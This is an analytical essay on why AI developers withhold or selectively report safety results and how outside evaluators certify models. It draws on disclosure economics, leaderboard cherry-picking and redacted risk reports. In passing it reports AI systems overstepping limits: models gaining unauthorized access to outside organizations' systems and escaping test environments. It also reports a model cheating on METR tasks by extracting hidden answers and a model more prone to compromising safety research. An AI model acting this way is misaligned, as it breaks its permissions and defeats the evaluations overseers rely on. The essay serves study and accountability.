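Buyers may not read a developer's silence as bad news because they think it may not have tested, because they trust it too much, or both. The silence looks the same in each case, but researchers could tell the explanations apart by asking buyers to predict how silent developers' models would score on a safety test, and then running the test. The predictions should be right on average if buyers are only uncertain about who has tested, but too optimistic if buyers are too trusting. Anyone can run such a test on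 a model with public weights, such as Llama 4, without the developer's help.

Buyers' reactions to news that a test exists would also help show why they don't read silence as bad news. If an employee mentions in an interview that the company ran a certain test, and the company still doesn't publish the result, buyers who had thought it might not have tested should think much worse of it. Buyers who trust silence would hardly react.

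A developer's disclosure may sometimes reveal that it had been withholding a result. Jung and Kwon pointed out that if investors learn bad news from another source and managers then disclose that things are not as bad as feared, the managers had probably been withholding the information. In the example, a developer with a score of 25 stays silent because silence earns it $30.90. If an outside researcher then publishes a damaging finding and customers will pay a silent developer only $15, the developer gains by publishing its score. If it ran the test before the finding appeared, it had been withholding the result. Many such cases would suggest that few silent developers are untested.

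The 2025 index also offers some evidence. Nine of the 13 companies did not publish risk results at release. In the example with evenly spread scores, that many would stay silent if the chance of having no result were about 48 percent, and roughly six of the nine would be untested. The comparison is rough, because the sample is small and nobody knows how the companies' results would be distributed. But 48 percent seems too high for companies of this size. Seven had published thresholds for unacceptable risk and only four published risk results at release, so at least three had thresholds but published too little about their own model's risks, or published it too late, to earn the point. A company can hardly apply such a threshold without measuring anything.

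For the best-known risks at the largest companies, silence is better explained by inattentive or trusting buyers than by the lack of a test result. For narrower questions, such as errors in patient records, it is quite possible that nobody has run the test. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 late, but the delay alone doesn't show whether Google already had the results at release or was still testing.

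Developers with more demanding customers disclose more, as we would expect if trusting buyers are part of the problem. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers and 22.5 for the two that serve mainly consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that businesses ask for more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. But Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39. The gap was also widest on training data and computing power, where IBM and Writer may have fewer secrets worth protecting than Google and OpenAI.

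## What does a developer lose by disclosing its safety methods?

A developer that has run a safety test may keep quiet about it because publishing would cost more than it would gain, even if buyers distrust silence. Jovanovic in 1982 and Verrecchia in 1983 added such a cost to the theory of disclosure. It may include the expense of having the information verified and a *proprietary cost*, which is what the developer loses to rivals, attackers or litigants by disclosing. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) defined proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of a company's cash flows.

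### Verrecchia's model

Suppose again that developers' scores on a safety test are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that customers pay $1 for each point they expect. Every developer has run the test, and customers know it. But publishing a score now costs a developer $15, because customers won't believe the score unless the developer reveals enough about its safeguards that rivals can copy some of the work.

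Smith derives the outcome in a few steps. Let c be the cost of publishing and P what customers pay a silent developer.

1. A developer with score s keeps s − c if it publishes, so it publishes only if s is at least P + c. Call this threshold T.
2. As before, P equals the average score of the silent developers, who are now those with scores below T.
3. Since P = T − c, the threshold must satisfy T − c = E(s | s < T).

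With evenly spread scores, the average below T is T/2, so T = 2c.

| Cost of publishing | Developers that stay silent | What a silent developer earns |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | Scores below 10 | $5 |
| $15 | Scores below 30 | $15 |
| $40 | Scores below 80 | $40 |
| $50 | All of them | $50 |

If publishing costs $15, a developer with a score of 29 would keep $14 by publishing but can earn $15 by staying silent, so it stays silent. If publishing costs $50, it isn't worthwhile even for a developer with a perfect score.

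When publishing is free, only developers with the lowest score stay silent. When it costs $15, developers with any score up to 30 stay silent, and customers who assumed the worst would undervalue nearly all of them. At $40, even developers that score 79, far above the average, stay silent. In Dye's model, by contrast, tested developers with above-average scores always publish.

Smith points out that these costs are a pure loss to the companies that pay them, because disclosure doesn't change the average price. When disclosure costs $15, 70 percent of developers publish, which lowers average earnings by $10.50. If developers could, they would all agree beforehand never to publish. The public might not want such an agreement, since what a developer loses by disclosing may be useful to others.

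### Rivals, attackers, investigators and time

Anthropic's risk reports illustrate these drawbacks because the company marks what it has removed and gives reasons. In its February 2026 report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work people give it, Anthropic said it had redacted text that would increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit." It gave the same reasons in its April report on another model, Mythos Preview.

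Anthropic made most of the redactions in its February sabotage risk report to keep information from rivals. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the full text, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic removed five passages and labeled four of them as intellectual property. METR thought this was appropriate, although one of the four was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Chinese AI firms had tried to copy Claude's capabilities, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Report Exposes Severe AI Misuse* (2026). Those attempts were aimed at capabilities, so they don't show how much Anthropic would lose if someone copied a safeguard.

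Attackers may be able to evade a safeguard once they know how it works. If a filter looks for the names of dangerous pathogens, anyone who knows this can use code names instead. Anthropic cited "public safety reasons" for removing the fifth passage, and METR would have added operational security to the label.

Regulators and litigants can use a disclosure as evidence. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during tests. The following month, Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, sent a letter asking Anthropic to release the logs publicly and answer a list of questions by 24 August (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). A follow-up letter from his office listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, such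 as which models and what period its review of 141,006 test runs had covered. Legal exposure is not one of the two reasons Anthropic gave for redaction, but a company that removed a passage to avoid a lawsuit would be unlikely to say so.

The most ordinary loss is **staff time**. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Before publishing it, Anthropic had its model Mythos 5 compare a draft with internal records, and the review contained three criticisms. Anthropic replied that two of them would have been worth addressing in more detail, given more time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

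### Results and methods

A developer usually loses less by publishing how often a safeguard fails, which is what a hospital wants to know, than by publishing how it built the safeguard, since rivals want that information.

An appeal to trade secrets is more plausible for a safety method than for a safety score. In the research on competition between companies that Smith summarizes, the effect of disclosure depends largely on whether good news for one company is also good news for its competitors. If a company reveals that it has unusually low costs, competitors may cut back, which adds to what the company gains by publishing. If it reveals that demand for everyone's product is strong, competitors expand and the company loses some of its gain. A high safety score resembles the first case because it may win customers from rivals without teaching them how to match it, whereas rivals can use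 a published method themselves.

Attackers can learn from results as well as methods. If a developer reports that its monitoring misses 30 percent of attacks that arrive in small pieces, attackers know what to try. But withholding a method makes the result harder to check. "Our monitor caught 95 percent of attacks" gives outsiders little evidence of safety if they don't know which attacks the company tested.

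### Reason or pretext?

A developer can have a real reason for secrecy and still be hiding a bad result. In the example where publishing costs every developer $15, those with scores above 30 publish anyway. A developer that stays silent therefore reveals that its score is below 30, even if it is telling the truth when it objects to the cost.

Buyers rarely know what disclosure would cost a particular developer. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) study companies that know their own disclosure cost when outsiders don't. The market price P of a company that stays silent must then satisfy P = E(s | s < P + c), where s is the value its information would reveal and c is its disclosure cost, which varies from one company to another. Two earlier models are special cases. Verrecchia's assumes that c is the same for every company, while Dye's assumes that c is zero for companies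 that have information and infinite for those that have none to disclose.

Suppose half of developers have secrets and would lose $30 to rivals or attackers by publishing, the other half would lose nothing, and customers can't tell which is which. If safety scores are evenly spread, a silent developer earns about $21.20. Developers without secrets hide scores below 21.2, and those with secrets hide scores below 51.2. About 29 percent of the silent developers have no secrets to protect, so for them secrecy is only a pretext. Their silence reduces what the silent developers with real secrets earn, which would be $30 if customers could see each developer's cost of publishing.

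One way to check whether a redaction is a pretext is to ask whether the developer could have published a vaguer version. METR concluded that revealing any of the five redacted passages in the February report would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It also thought Anthropic could have published some information from one passage with little downside. The redacted material did not greatly influence METR's conclusions, so it is unlikely that Anthropic was using those redactions to hide a serious risk.

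A redaction in the August report is harder to defend. Anthropic removed its whole account of an incident that the Mythos 5 review ranked among the most informative about the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developer intended. The review argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. It acknowledged the conflict of interest in a model judging its own developer, but The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the criticisms fair. The account also concerns how a model behaved, and a company seldom needs to hide that completely to protect a trade secret. Anthropic may still have had a good reason, such as protecting someone else's confidential information.

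Readers learn even less when a developer redacts a section's topic as well as its content. The table of contents of Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026, has an entry that reads only "Appendix redacted."

### When full disclosure survives the cost

Bertomeu and colleagues show that even when disclosure has a cost, every company may still disclose, as long as the cost never exceeds the value of what the company reveals. A fixed cost of $15 fails this condition, because a developer whose score of 10 is worth $10 would lose $5 by publishing. Their result contradicts what economists often say, which is that any cost of disclosure is enough to make some companies withhold bad news.

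The loss from publishing may instead grow with the quality of a developer's safeguard, since rivals would find little to copy in a poor one. Suppose each developer loses a fifth of its score by publishing, so that one with score s keeps 0.8s. If silent developers earned P, those with scores below 1.25P would stay silent, and their average score would be 0.625P. That is less than P unless P is zero, so no developer gains by staying silent and all of them publish.

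If publishing cost 60 percent of the score, universal silence would also be an equilibrium, because a developer with a perfect score would keep $40 by publishing but could earn $50 by staying silent. Full disclosure would remain possible, but Bertomeu and colleagues consider it less plausible when an equilibrium with some silence exists. They argue that the developers that would benefit from silence could persuade customers to interpret it more generously.

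Even with a fixed cost of publishing, no developer may stay silent if disastrous scores are common enough. In one example, scores have no lower limit and very bad ones are fairly likely. As long as the cost is smaller than the average distance of a score from the midpoint, there is no equilibrium in which some developers stay silent, because silence would make a developer look so bad that publishing would always be better. A purchasing officer who thinks some models could fail catastrophically has a similar reason to penalize silence heavily.

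Bertomeu and colleagues also tested their model on 19,060 yearly observations of whether companies published earnings forecasts. Companies often published unfavorable forecasts, which they would never do if every company faced the same fixed cost of disclosure. The estimated costs varied so much that about a third were negative under the model, meaning the company gained something from disclosure besides a better share price. An AI developer might similarly gain by attracting researchers who want to publish their work.

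### When copying helps the public

If a rival copies a safeguard, the developer that invented it loses an advantage, but the rival's customers are safer. Disclosing a failure can also help other developers improve their safety. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, which prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic found its three incidents in that review, then urged other developers to do the same. In August, Anthropic revealed that for eleven months its filters against biological weapons had not run on conversations with contractors who rated its models. It said it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps.

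A developer pays the cost of disclosure while much of the benefit goes to others, so it will publish less than is best for the public. If disclosure costs $15, a developer that scores 25 is $5 better off staying silent. But if rivals could use its method to prevent $40 of harm to their customers, the public would lose far more from its silence than the developer gains.

Protection against attackers is a better public justification for secrecy than protection against rivals. When an attacker learns how to evade a filter, the developer and the public both lose. When a rival copies a safety method, the public can benefit. But some training methods make a model more capable as well as safer, and a less careful rival might use only the part that improves capability.

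### Disclosing to fewer people, or later

Developers can tell each other things they would not publish, for example through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several large developers founded in 2023. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic shared the findings of its September 2026 misuse report with government authorities and other AI companies. Private sharing keeps details from most attackers, but rivals still learn them, and it doesn't inform customers, such as a hospital choosing a model. Brundage suggested that developers limit their risk by sharing a little at a time and continuing only if the others reciprocate. He also thought a legal duty to disclose could help, because no company would then put itself at a commercial disadvantage by going first.

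An outsider can also check the redactions. Anthropic (2025) gave METR the full text of its pilot risk report and asked whether the redactions were appropriate, and METR (2025) found them justified on balance. In its 2025 and 2026 reviews, METR considered the scope of the redactions, the stated reasons, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. In the example with hidden costs, a trusted reviewer who identified the developers with real secrets would raise what those developers earn by staying silent from $21.20 to $30, and the developers without secrets would have to publish.

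Such a review covers only what the reviewer sees. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included in the 2026 report the further information it had given METR privately. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was moderately reassured by the August report, but only by presuming that Anthropic was not silently omitting the worst. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of that report but had not.

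Finally, a developer can publish in stages. A month after Anthropic disclosed the three incidents, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described some of the changes the company had made and said that a fuller analysis and a planned independent review by METR would follow. Anthropic later released the transcript of the incident that worried it most, so that others could build on its analysis. Waiting to publish details until a flaw is fixed removes much of the danger from attackers and gives staff time to write a proper account. Waiting is less useful for a method that rivals would still want to copy a year later.

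## Which results do model launches report, and which do they leave out?

A redaction at least shows readers that something is missing, but outsiders see no sign of a test that a developer ran and never mentioned. Developers usually launch a model with a blog post that advertises its best scores and a system card that gives more detail, although some release models without a card. These documents can mislead even when every number in them is true, because the developer chose the tests, settings, model version and comparison models.

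Suppose a launch post reports that a new model makes errors in 2 percent of patient summaries, compared with 6 percent for its predecessor. A hospital purchasing officer couldn't tell from those percentages whether the developer tested only short records, let only the new model check its own work, tested a version it never released, or left out a rival with an error rate of 1 percent.

A developer may help create the test whose results it reports. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished mathematics problems, and that the public learned of this only on the day OpenAI unveiled its o3 model. That model scored a little over 25 percent, while earlier models had scored less than 2 percent. Readers would have wanted to know about the funding, although it doesn't make the score wrong.

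### The best of ten runs

A model's answers vary from run to run, so it rarely gets the same score twice. Suppose a model averages 80 on a safety test over many runs, and its scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, so about two-thirds of them fall between 78 and 82. If the developer runs the test ten times and publishes only the best score, the published score will be about 83 on average.

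The best score from N runs averages μ + σ × m, where μ is the model's true average, σ is the standard deviation of its scores, and m is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard bell curve. For ten runs, m is about 1.54, so if the standard deviation is 2 points, the best score is on average 2 × 1.54, or about 3.1 points, above the true average.

| Runs | Average overstatement if the developer publishes the best |
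|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |
| 50 | 4.5 points |

A rival that runs the test once on a model whose true average is 82 will typically publish 82, and its model will appear less safe.

A skeptical reader who knows that the developer ran the test ten times can subtract 3.1 points and be right on average. If she doesn't know, the right correction could be anything from zero to 4.5 points or more. If she believes that half of developers run the test once and half run it ten times, she might take about 1.5 points off every score, which undervalues the developers that ran it once. Those developers can't easily prove it, so they have a reason to run it ten times too. If everyone does, the ranking is right again on average, but every score is about 3 points too high.

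A developer could avoid the problem by publishing the average of its ten runs. The average has no upward bias, and its standard deviation is only about 0.6 points.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of developers leaving out results concerns Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena. Users type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some developers privately tested many variants of a model before release, and that the scores of the variants they didn't release stayed unpublished. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google.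 They found none from academic laboratories.

As an experiment in March 2025, they also submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two versions of a larger model, each slightly better on different tests, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. A developer that could hide the lower score would have gained several places each time, even in the first case, where the two models were identical.

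LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the confidence intervals for the two identical copies overlap, so the difference was within statistical noise. That is true, but a developer that picks the best of several scores benefits from that noise. LMArena's better objection concerns the size of the effect. It calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, whereas Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains. LMArena said their simulation depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. The simulated figures are also hard to reconcile, since *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

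LMArena also argued that private testing helps developers find their best model, which is good for users. The top variant's higher score does partly reflect better quality. If ten variants differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 2 points, and measurement noise has the same standard deviation, the top scorer will be about 4.4 points above the average variant. About half of that lead will be quality and half luck. The half due to luck disappears once new users vote on the released model. Under its September 2025 policy, LMArena therefore marks such a score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

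The same policy lets any developer test several variants and gives the results only to that developer. The programmer Simon Willison had criticized LMArena's first reply for not addressing this. The public still doesn't learn how the other 26 variants did, although those results would help people judge how reliably a company builds good models. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge this. It gives them a motive to complain, but others can easily repeat the experiment with identical copies.

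### Two scores on the same day

The choice of settings can affect a score far more than luck does. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that its new model had scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that a player must work out without instructions. On the same day, ARC Prize, the foundation that created the test, published both that score and a second score of 62.7 percent.

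The two scores came from different harnesses, the software that passes information to a model and manages its memory. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to decide which notes to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists scores for six levels of reasoning effort, meaning how much the model works through a problem before acting.

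| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI states in the small print of its post that its scores are the highest achieved at any effort level. With the Provider Adapter, the best of the six effort levels scored only 1.6 points above their average, while the choice of harness added 37 points to the best score.

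Both scores are legitimate, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare developers, and the other harness to see how well a model does with its own developer's tools. A customer who will use those tools may care more about the 99.9 percent score. OpenAI also disclosed its harness in a footnote, where it said the settings better matched real-world use and did not specifically target this test.

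OpenAI's comparison with its previous model is harder to defend, because the two scores came from different harnesses. Its table put Astra's 99.9 percent beside 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that Astra scored 62.7 percent on the Standard harness, still a large improvement, and admits that the site's launch coverage repeated the misleading comparison. A different harness can raise rivals' scores too. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in OpenAI's table but cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

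Settings affect safety results in the same way. On an internal OpenAI test of whether models cause harm while operating a computer, Sol failed 22.0 percent of the time and Astra 2.4 percent, so Astra looks about nine times safer. With an automatic reviewer checking the models' actions, the rates were 4.3 and 1.8 percent, so Astra looks only 2.4 times safer. OpenAI published both pairs, but a developer could publish either one alone without saying anything false.

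### Numbers that changed after publication

OpenAI also revised several scores in the Astra post within hours. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the page. Astra's reported rate of hallucination (false statements presented as fact) went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back. Sol's reported success rate on a hacking test went from 5.5 percent to 11.5 percent, and OpenAI said it was considering restoring the lower figure because the higher one came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. Some revisions favored Anthropic's models.

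OpenAI said that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points and that it had made corrections so that users could make meaningful comparisons. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the corrections. He said the model version, settings and grading often change until the last days before a launch, but he wanted companies to explain what changed when they revise a score.

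Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, were more suspicious, because a company can rerun tests under different conditions until the numbers improve. They complained that Astra's system card doesn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the drop from 4.2 to 2 percent is likely to be chance. Chance could easily explain the drop if the test had 100 questions, but with 10,000 questions, something about the test or the model almost certainly changed.

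### Bad results in a long card

A card can also report a bad result where few people will notice it. The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four of the company's earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. According to its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depend on Anthropic's internal software, its own grading methods, very large computing budgets or settings it doesn't offer customers.

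CAISS was more critical of how the card presents safety. The card includes three unfavorable results, but under what CAISS called a reassuring headline. The UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at handling risks of self-harm and at blocking prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material a model reads.

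This is weaker evidence of concealment than an omission would be. CAISS knew about the regressions because Anthropic had published them. It rated Anthropic above OpenAI and Google for its comparisons with competitors and its disclosure of contamination, where a model has seen test material during training. CAISS also found similar regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Anthropic publicly corrected the card two days after release, noting in a list of changes that Fable 5 had achieved its best result on one test at high effort, not maximum effort. Still, a purchasing officer who reads only the summary of a long card could miss a sevenfold increase.

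The Astra launch post reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's and that Astra scores worse than Claude models on some capability tests. But the monitoring result appears only in the text, not in the post's 40-row table of scores.

Six of those rows concern alignment, and only one of them gives a score for another company's model, compared with 26 of the other 34 rows. OpenAI called Astra the world's most aligned model, but the table compares its alignment with rivals' on only one benchmark, which is internal. OpenAI made that comparison carefully, running the models on the same generic harness without extra protections. The difference between the alignment rows and the others need not reflect a wish to hide anything, since rivals' scores are easier to find for well-known public tests than for tests a company has just invented.

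Researchers do not seem to have counted safety and capability results in this way across many launches. The closest work is the 2025 transparency index, which found that far more companies publish capability results than risk results. Other studies assess the quality of safety reporting. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked recent reports against STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, and found transparency still limited in some areas. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

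### When a low score is the good result

A developer that wants to show that its model can't help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon benefits from a low score, and it can get one by not trying very hard. Researchers call the effort to get a model's best performance *elicitation*, for example by giving it suitable tools or several attempts. A model that succeeds in 15 percent of independent attempts has about an 80 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten, and an attacker can usually try ten times.

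*AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives examples of how much poor elicitation can lower a score. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it as about 0.72 by counting several attempts. Meta concluded that a model lacked dangerous hacking skills, but when other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5 to 100 percent. Stein-Perlman called his examples cherry-picked, because the public information didn't allow a systematic analysis, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

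His main criticism was that companies didn't explain why their results showed that a model was safe. OpenAI reported four biological tests of o3. The model did well on the first and matched or beat human experts on the other three, yet OpenAI concluded that it was still below the company's threshold for high risk. OpenAI didn't say what score would have changed that conclusion. A commenter replied that very high thresholds are reasonable because tests demand less memory and learning than real work does. That may justify a high threshold, but a company that makes this argument can still state its threshold.

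The hacking results reported at launches in September 2026 partly answer his objection. OpenAI tested Astra without its normal safeguards and, on one test of analyzing software, reported scores of 88.0 percent with one attempt and 99.2 percent with four. It also concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of danger, at which OpenAI's own rules require the strongest precautions. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described their hacking abilities as the strongest of any model the company had released. When a company concedes that a model is dangerous, readers have less reason to worry that it tested too gently. They still need to know whether the safeguards work, which is measured by the share of attacks that get through, and the developer again wants that number to be low.

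### What outsiders would need

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) lists five types of safety claim, the material outsiders would need to evaluate them, and what developers typically leave out. NeurIPS is a leading machine learning conference.

| Claim | What an outsider needs | What is typically missing |
|---|---|---|
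| The model refuses most harmful requests | The requests, the grading method and the model version | The requests, the graders' instructions and the reason for the pass mark |
| Training made the model less harmful | The original model, details of the training and the test procedure | Nearly all of the software used to train and test it |
| Outside experts found no dangerous ability | Their procedure, the danger threshold and the scope of the test | The procedure and the reason for the threshold |
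| The model resists attempts to bypass its rules | The attacks, the rules, the grading method and the model version | The attacks and the grading method |
| The model poses a low risk overall | The scope, methods, scoring and evaluators' qualifications | A clear method and access for independent evaluators |

The entries are the researchers' judgment, not a count, but they match complaints about particular cards. Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish descriptive claims, such as a score, from normative ones, such as "safe enough to release," and argue that the most consequential claims are often the hardest to reproduce. Stanford HAI advises policymakers to apply the same distinction by asking what a company claims, what it tested and whether the two match.

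Some material has to stay secret, since publishing the questions in a test for biological weapons could help someone make a weapon. Vishwarupe and colleagues would let a confidential panel review such evidence. If even confidential review were too dangerous, researchers submitting a paper could still mention the claim as background but could not use it to conclude that a model is below a danger threshold. The rule would apply only to papers submitted to the conference, so it wouldn't cover a system card unless developers or regulators adopted it too.

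### Fixed tests and advance registration

A regulator or industry body could instead require every developer to run the same tests, with the same settings and number of runs, and publish every result. This would stop developers from choosing flattering tests and comparisons. A missing score would be obvious, so buyers could treat it as bad news, as Grossman and Milgrom assumed they would.

If there were a fixed list of tests to report, developers would train their models for those tests. When Singh and colleagues added Chatbot Arena data to a model's training, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by a model, and so isn't representative of LMArena's constantly changing site. But a fixed list would have the same weakness as ArenaHard,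 and it would also go out of date. OpenAI built one of its alignment tests for Astra in response to an incident in July, so a list written a year earlier wouldn't have included it.

Advance registration would leave developers free to choose their tests. A developer would tell an independent registry in advance which model version it plans to test, with what settings, how many times, and what result would count as dangerous. Afterward it would have to report every registered result. Medical researchers register clinical trials for similar reasons. The purchasing officer would then know that a score was the best of ten and could subtract the 3 points. Registration would also meet Stein-Perlman's demand that companies say beforehand what would change their minds.

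A developer could cheat by running a test in secret and registering it only if the result was good. This is harder when an outside organization holds the questions and runs the test, because it can count the attempts. LMArena, for instance, knows how many variants each developer has submitted. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every variant's score and to limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. Registration would also have to allow for the late changes that Chen described. A developer could amend its entry up to the launch, as long as the registry kept the earlier versions and the reasons for each change.

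## Does testing by outside evaluators certify that a model is safe?

An outside organization that runs a test can count the developer's attempts. It can also certify a claim when the developer can't publish the evidence for it. Suppose a developer claims that its filter stops 95 percent of requests for help with biological weapons. Explaining how the filter works would help people evade it. But if an evaluator studies the filter, attacks it for a month and reports that the claim is true, a hospital can rely on the claim without learning how the filter works.

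The hospital now has to trust the evaluator. An evaluator needs access to the model, the competence to recognize its flaws, independence from the developer for work, and the freedom to publish its findings. If it lacks any one of these, its approval may be worthless.

A developer fears that evaluators with access to its model will leak its methods, and evaluators fear that the developer will see their unpublished questions and train its next model to answer them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that testing arrangements have to protect both sides' secrets.

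### Why an honest certifier may reveal little

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a certifier that can learn a seller's quality perfectly and never lies. The certifier announces a fee and a rule for what it will reveal, and each seller then decides whether to pay. Lizzeri found that a certifier with no competitors may earn the most by revealing almost nothing.

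Suppose again that developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that customers pay $1 for each point they expect, and that there is only one certifier. If it publishes exact scores, its fee works like the disclosure cost in Verrecchia's model, so at a fee of $25, developers with scores below 50 don't buy certification. That is the most profitable fee, and it brings in an average of $12.50 per developer in the market.

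The certifier earns about four times as much if it gives every paying developer the same certificate. Customers expect a score of 50 from a certified developer. They assume the worst about an uncertified one and pay it nothing. Every developer will therefore pay just under $50 for the certificate, even the one with a score of 95, which would much rather buy proof of its score but can't get it anywhere. Since all the developers have the same certificate, customers can't use it to tell which ones scored higher.

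If some models do more harm than good, the certifier has a reason to screen them out. Suppose a model's value to customers is spread evenly from −$50 to $100. A certifier that passes every model can charge each developer $25. If it passes only models worth at least zero, it can charge $50 to two-thirds of developers, or about $33 per developer in the market. A stricter standard would lose more revenue from excluded developers than it gained from higher fees. With a pass mark of $50, for example, the certifier could charge $75, but only a third of developers would qualify, so revenue would fall to $25 per developer in the market. The certificate therefore shows only that a model met a minimum standard.

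A competing certifier could change this by offering exact scores for $5. The developer with a score of 95 would switch, because it would keep $90 instead of almost nothing. Once the best developers have left, the uninformative certificate is worth less, so the next best leave too, and the market unravels toward full disclosure.

In Lizzeri's model, the certifier sets the terms, but in AI the developers usually do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power." Some evaluators also charge no fee. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products, but it has disclosed that this free use and the chance to work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. In AI, then, the developer usually chooses how much the certificate will reveal, and a developer with something to hide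 has little reason to choose a detailed one.

### Who tests, and on what terms

The best-known public testing bodies are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Taxpayers fund both, so neither depends on developers for money, but both depend on them for early access to models. In 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all sharing models with both governments' testers, although no regulation required it.

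Evaluators used to see mostly finished models, but that has been changing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of o3 had received early checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before training is complete, as well as the final candidates for launch. The testers included both governments' institutes, METR, and Apollo Research, which specializes in testing whether models scheme against the people who train them.

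METR has been unusually open about the terms on which it tests models. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had online access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. It could read the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR signed a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. The informal understanding was that they would check only for confidential material, and METR says that none of its conclusions changed as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on nonpublic information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight."

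The test also had a problem that better terms wouldn't have solved. METR estimates how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model fails it half the time. Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither number robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models, based partly on scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the general trend.

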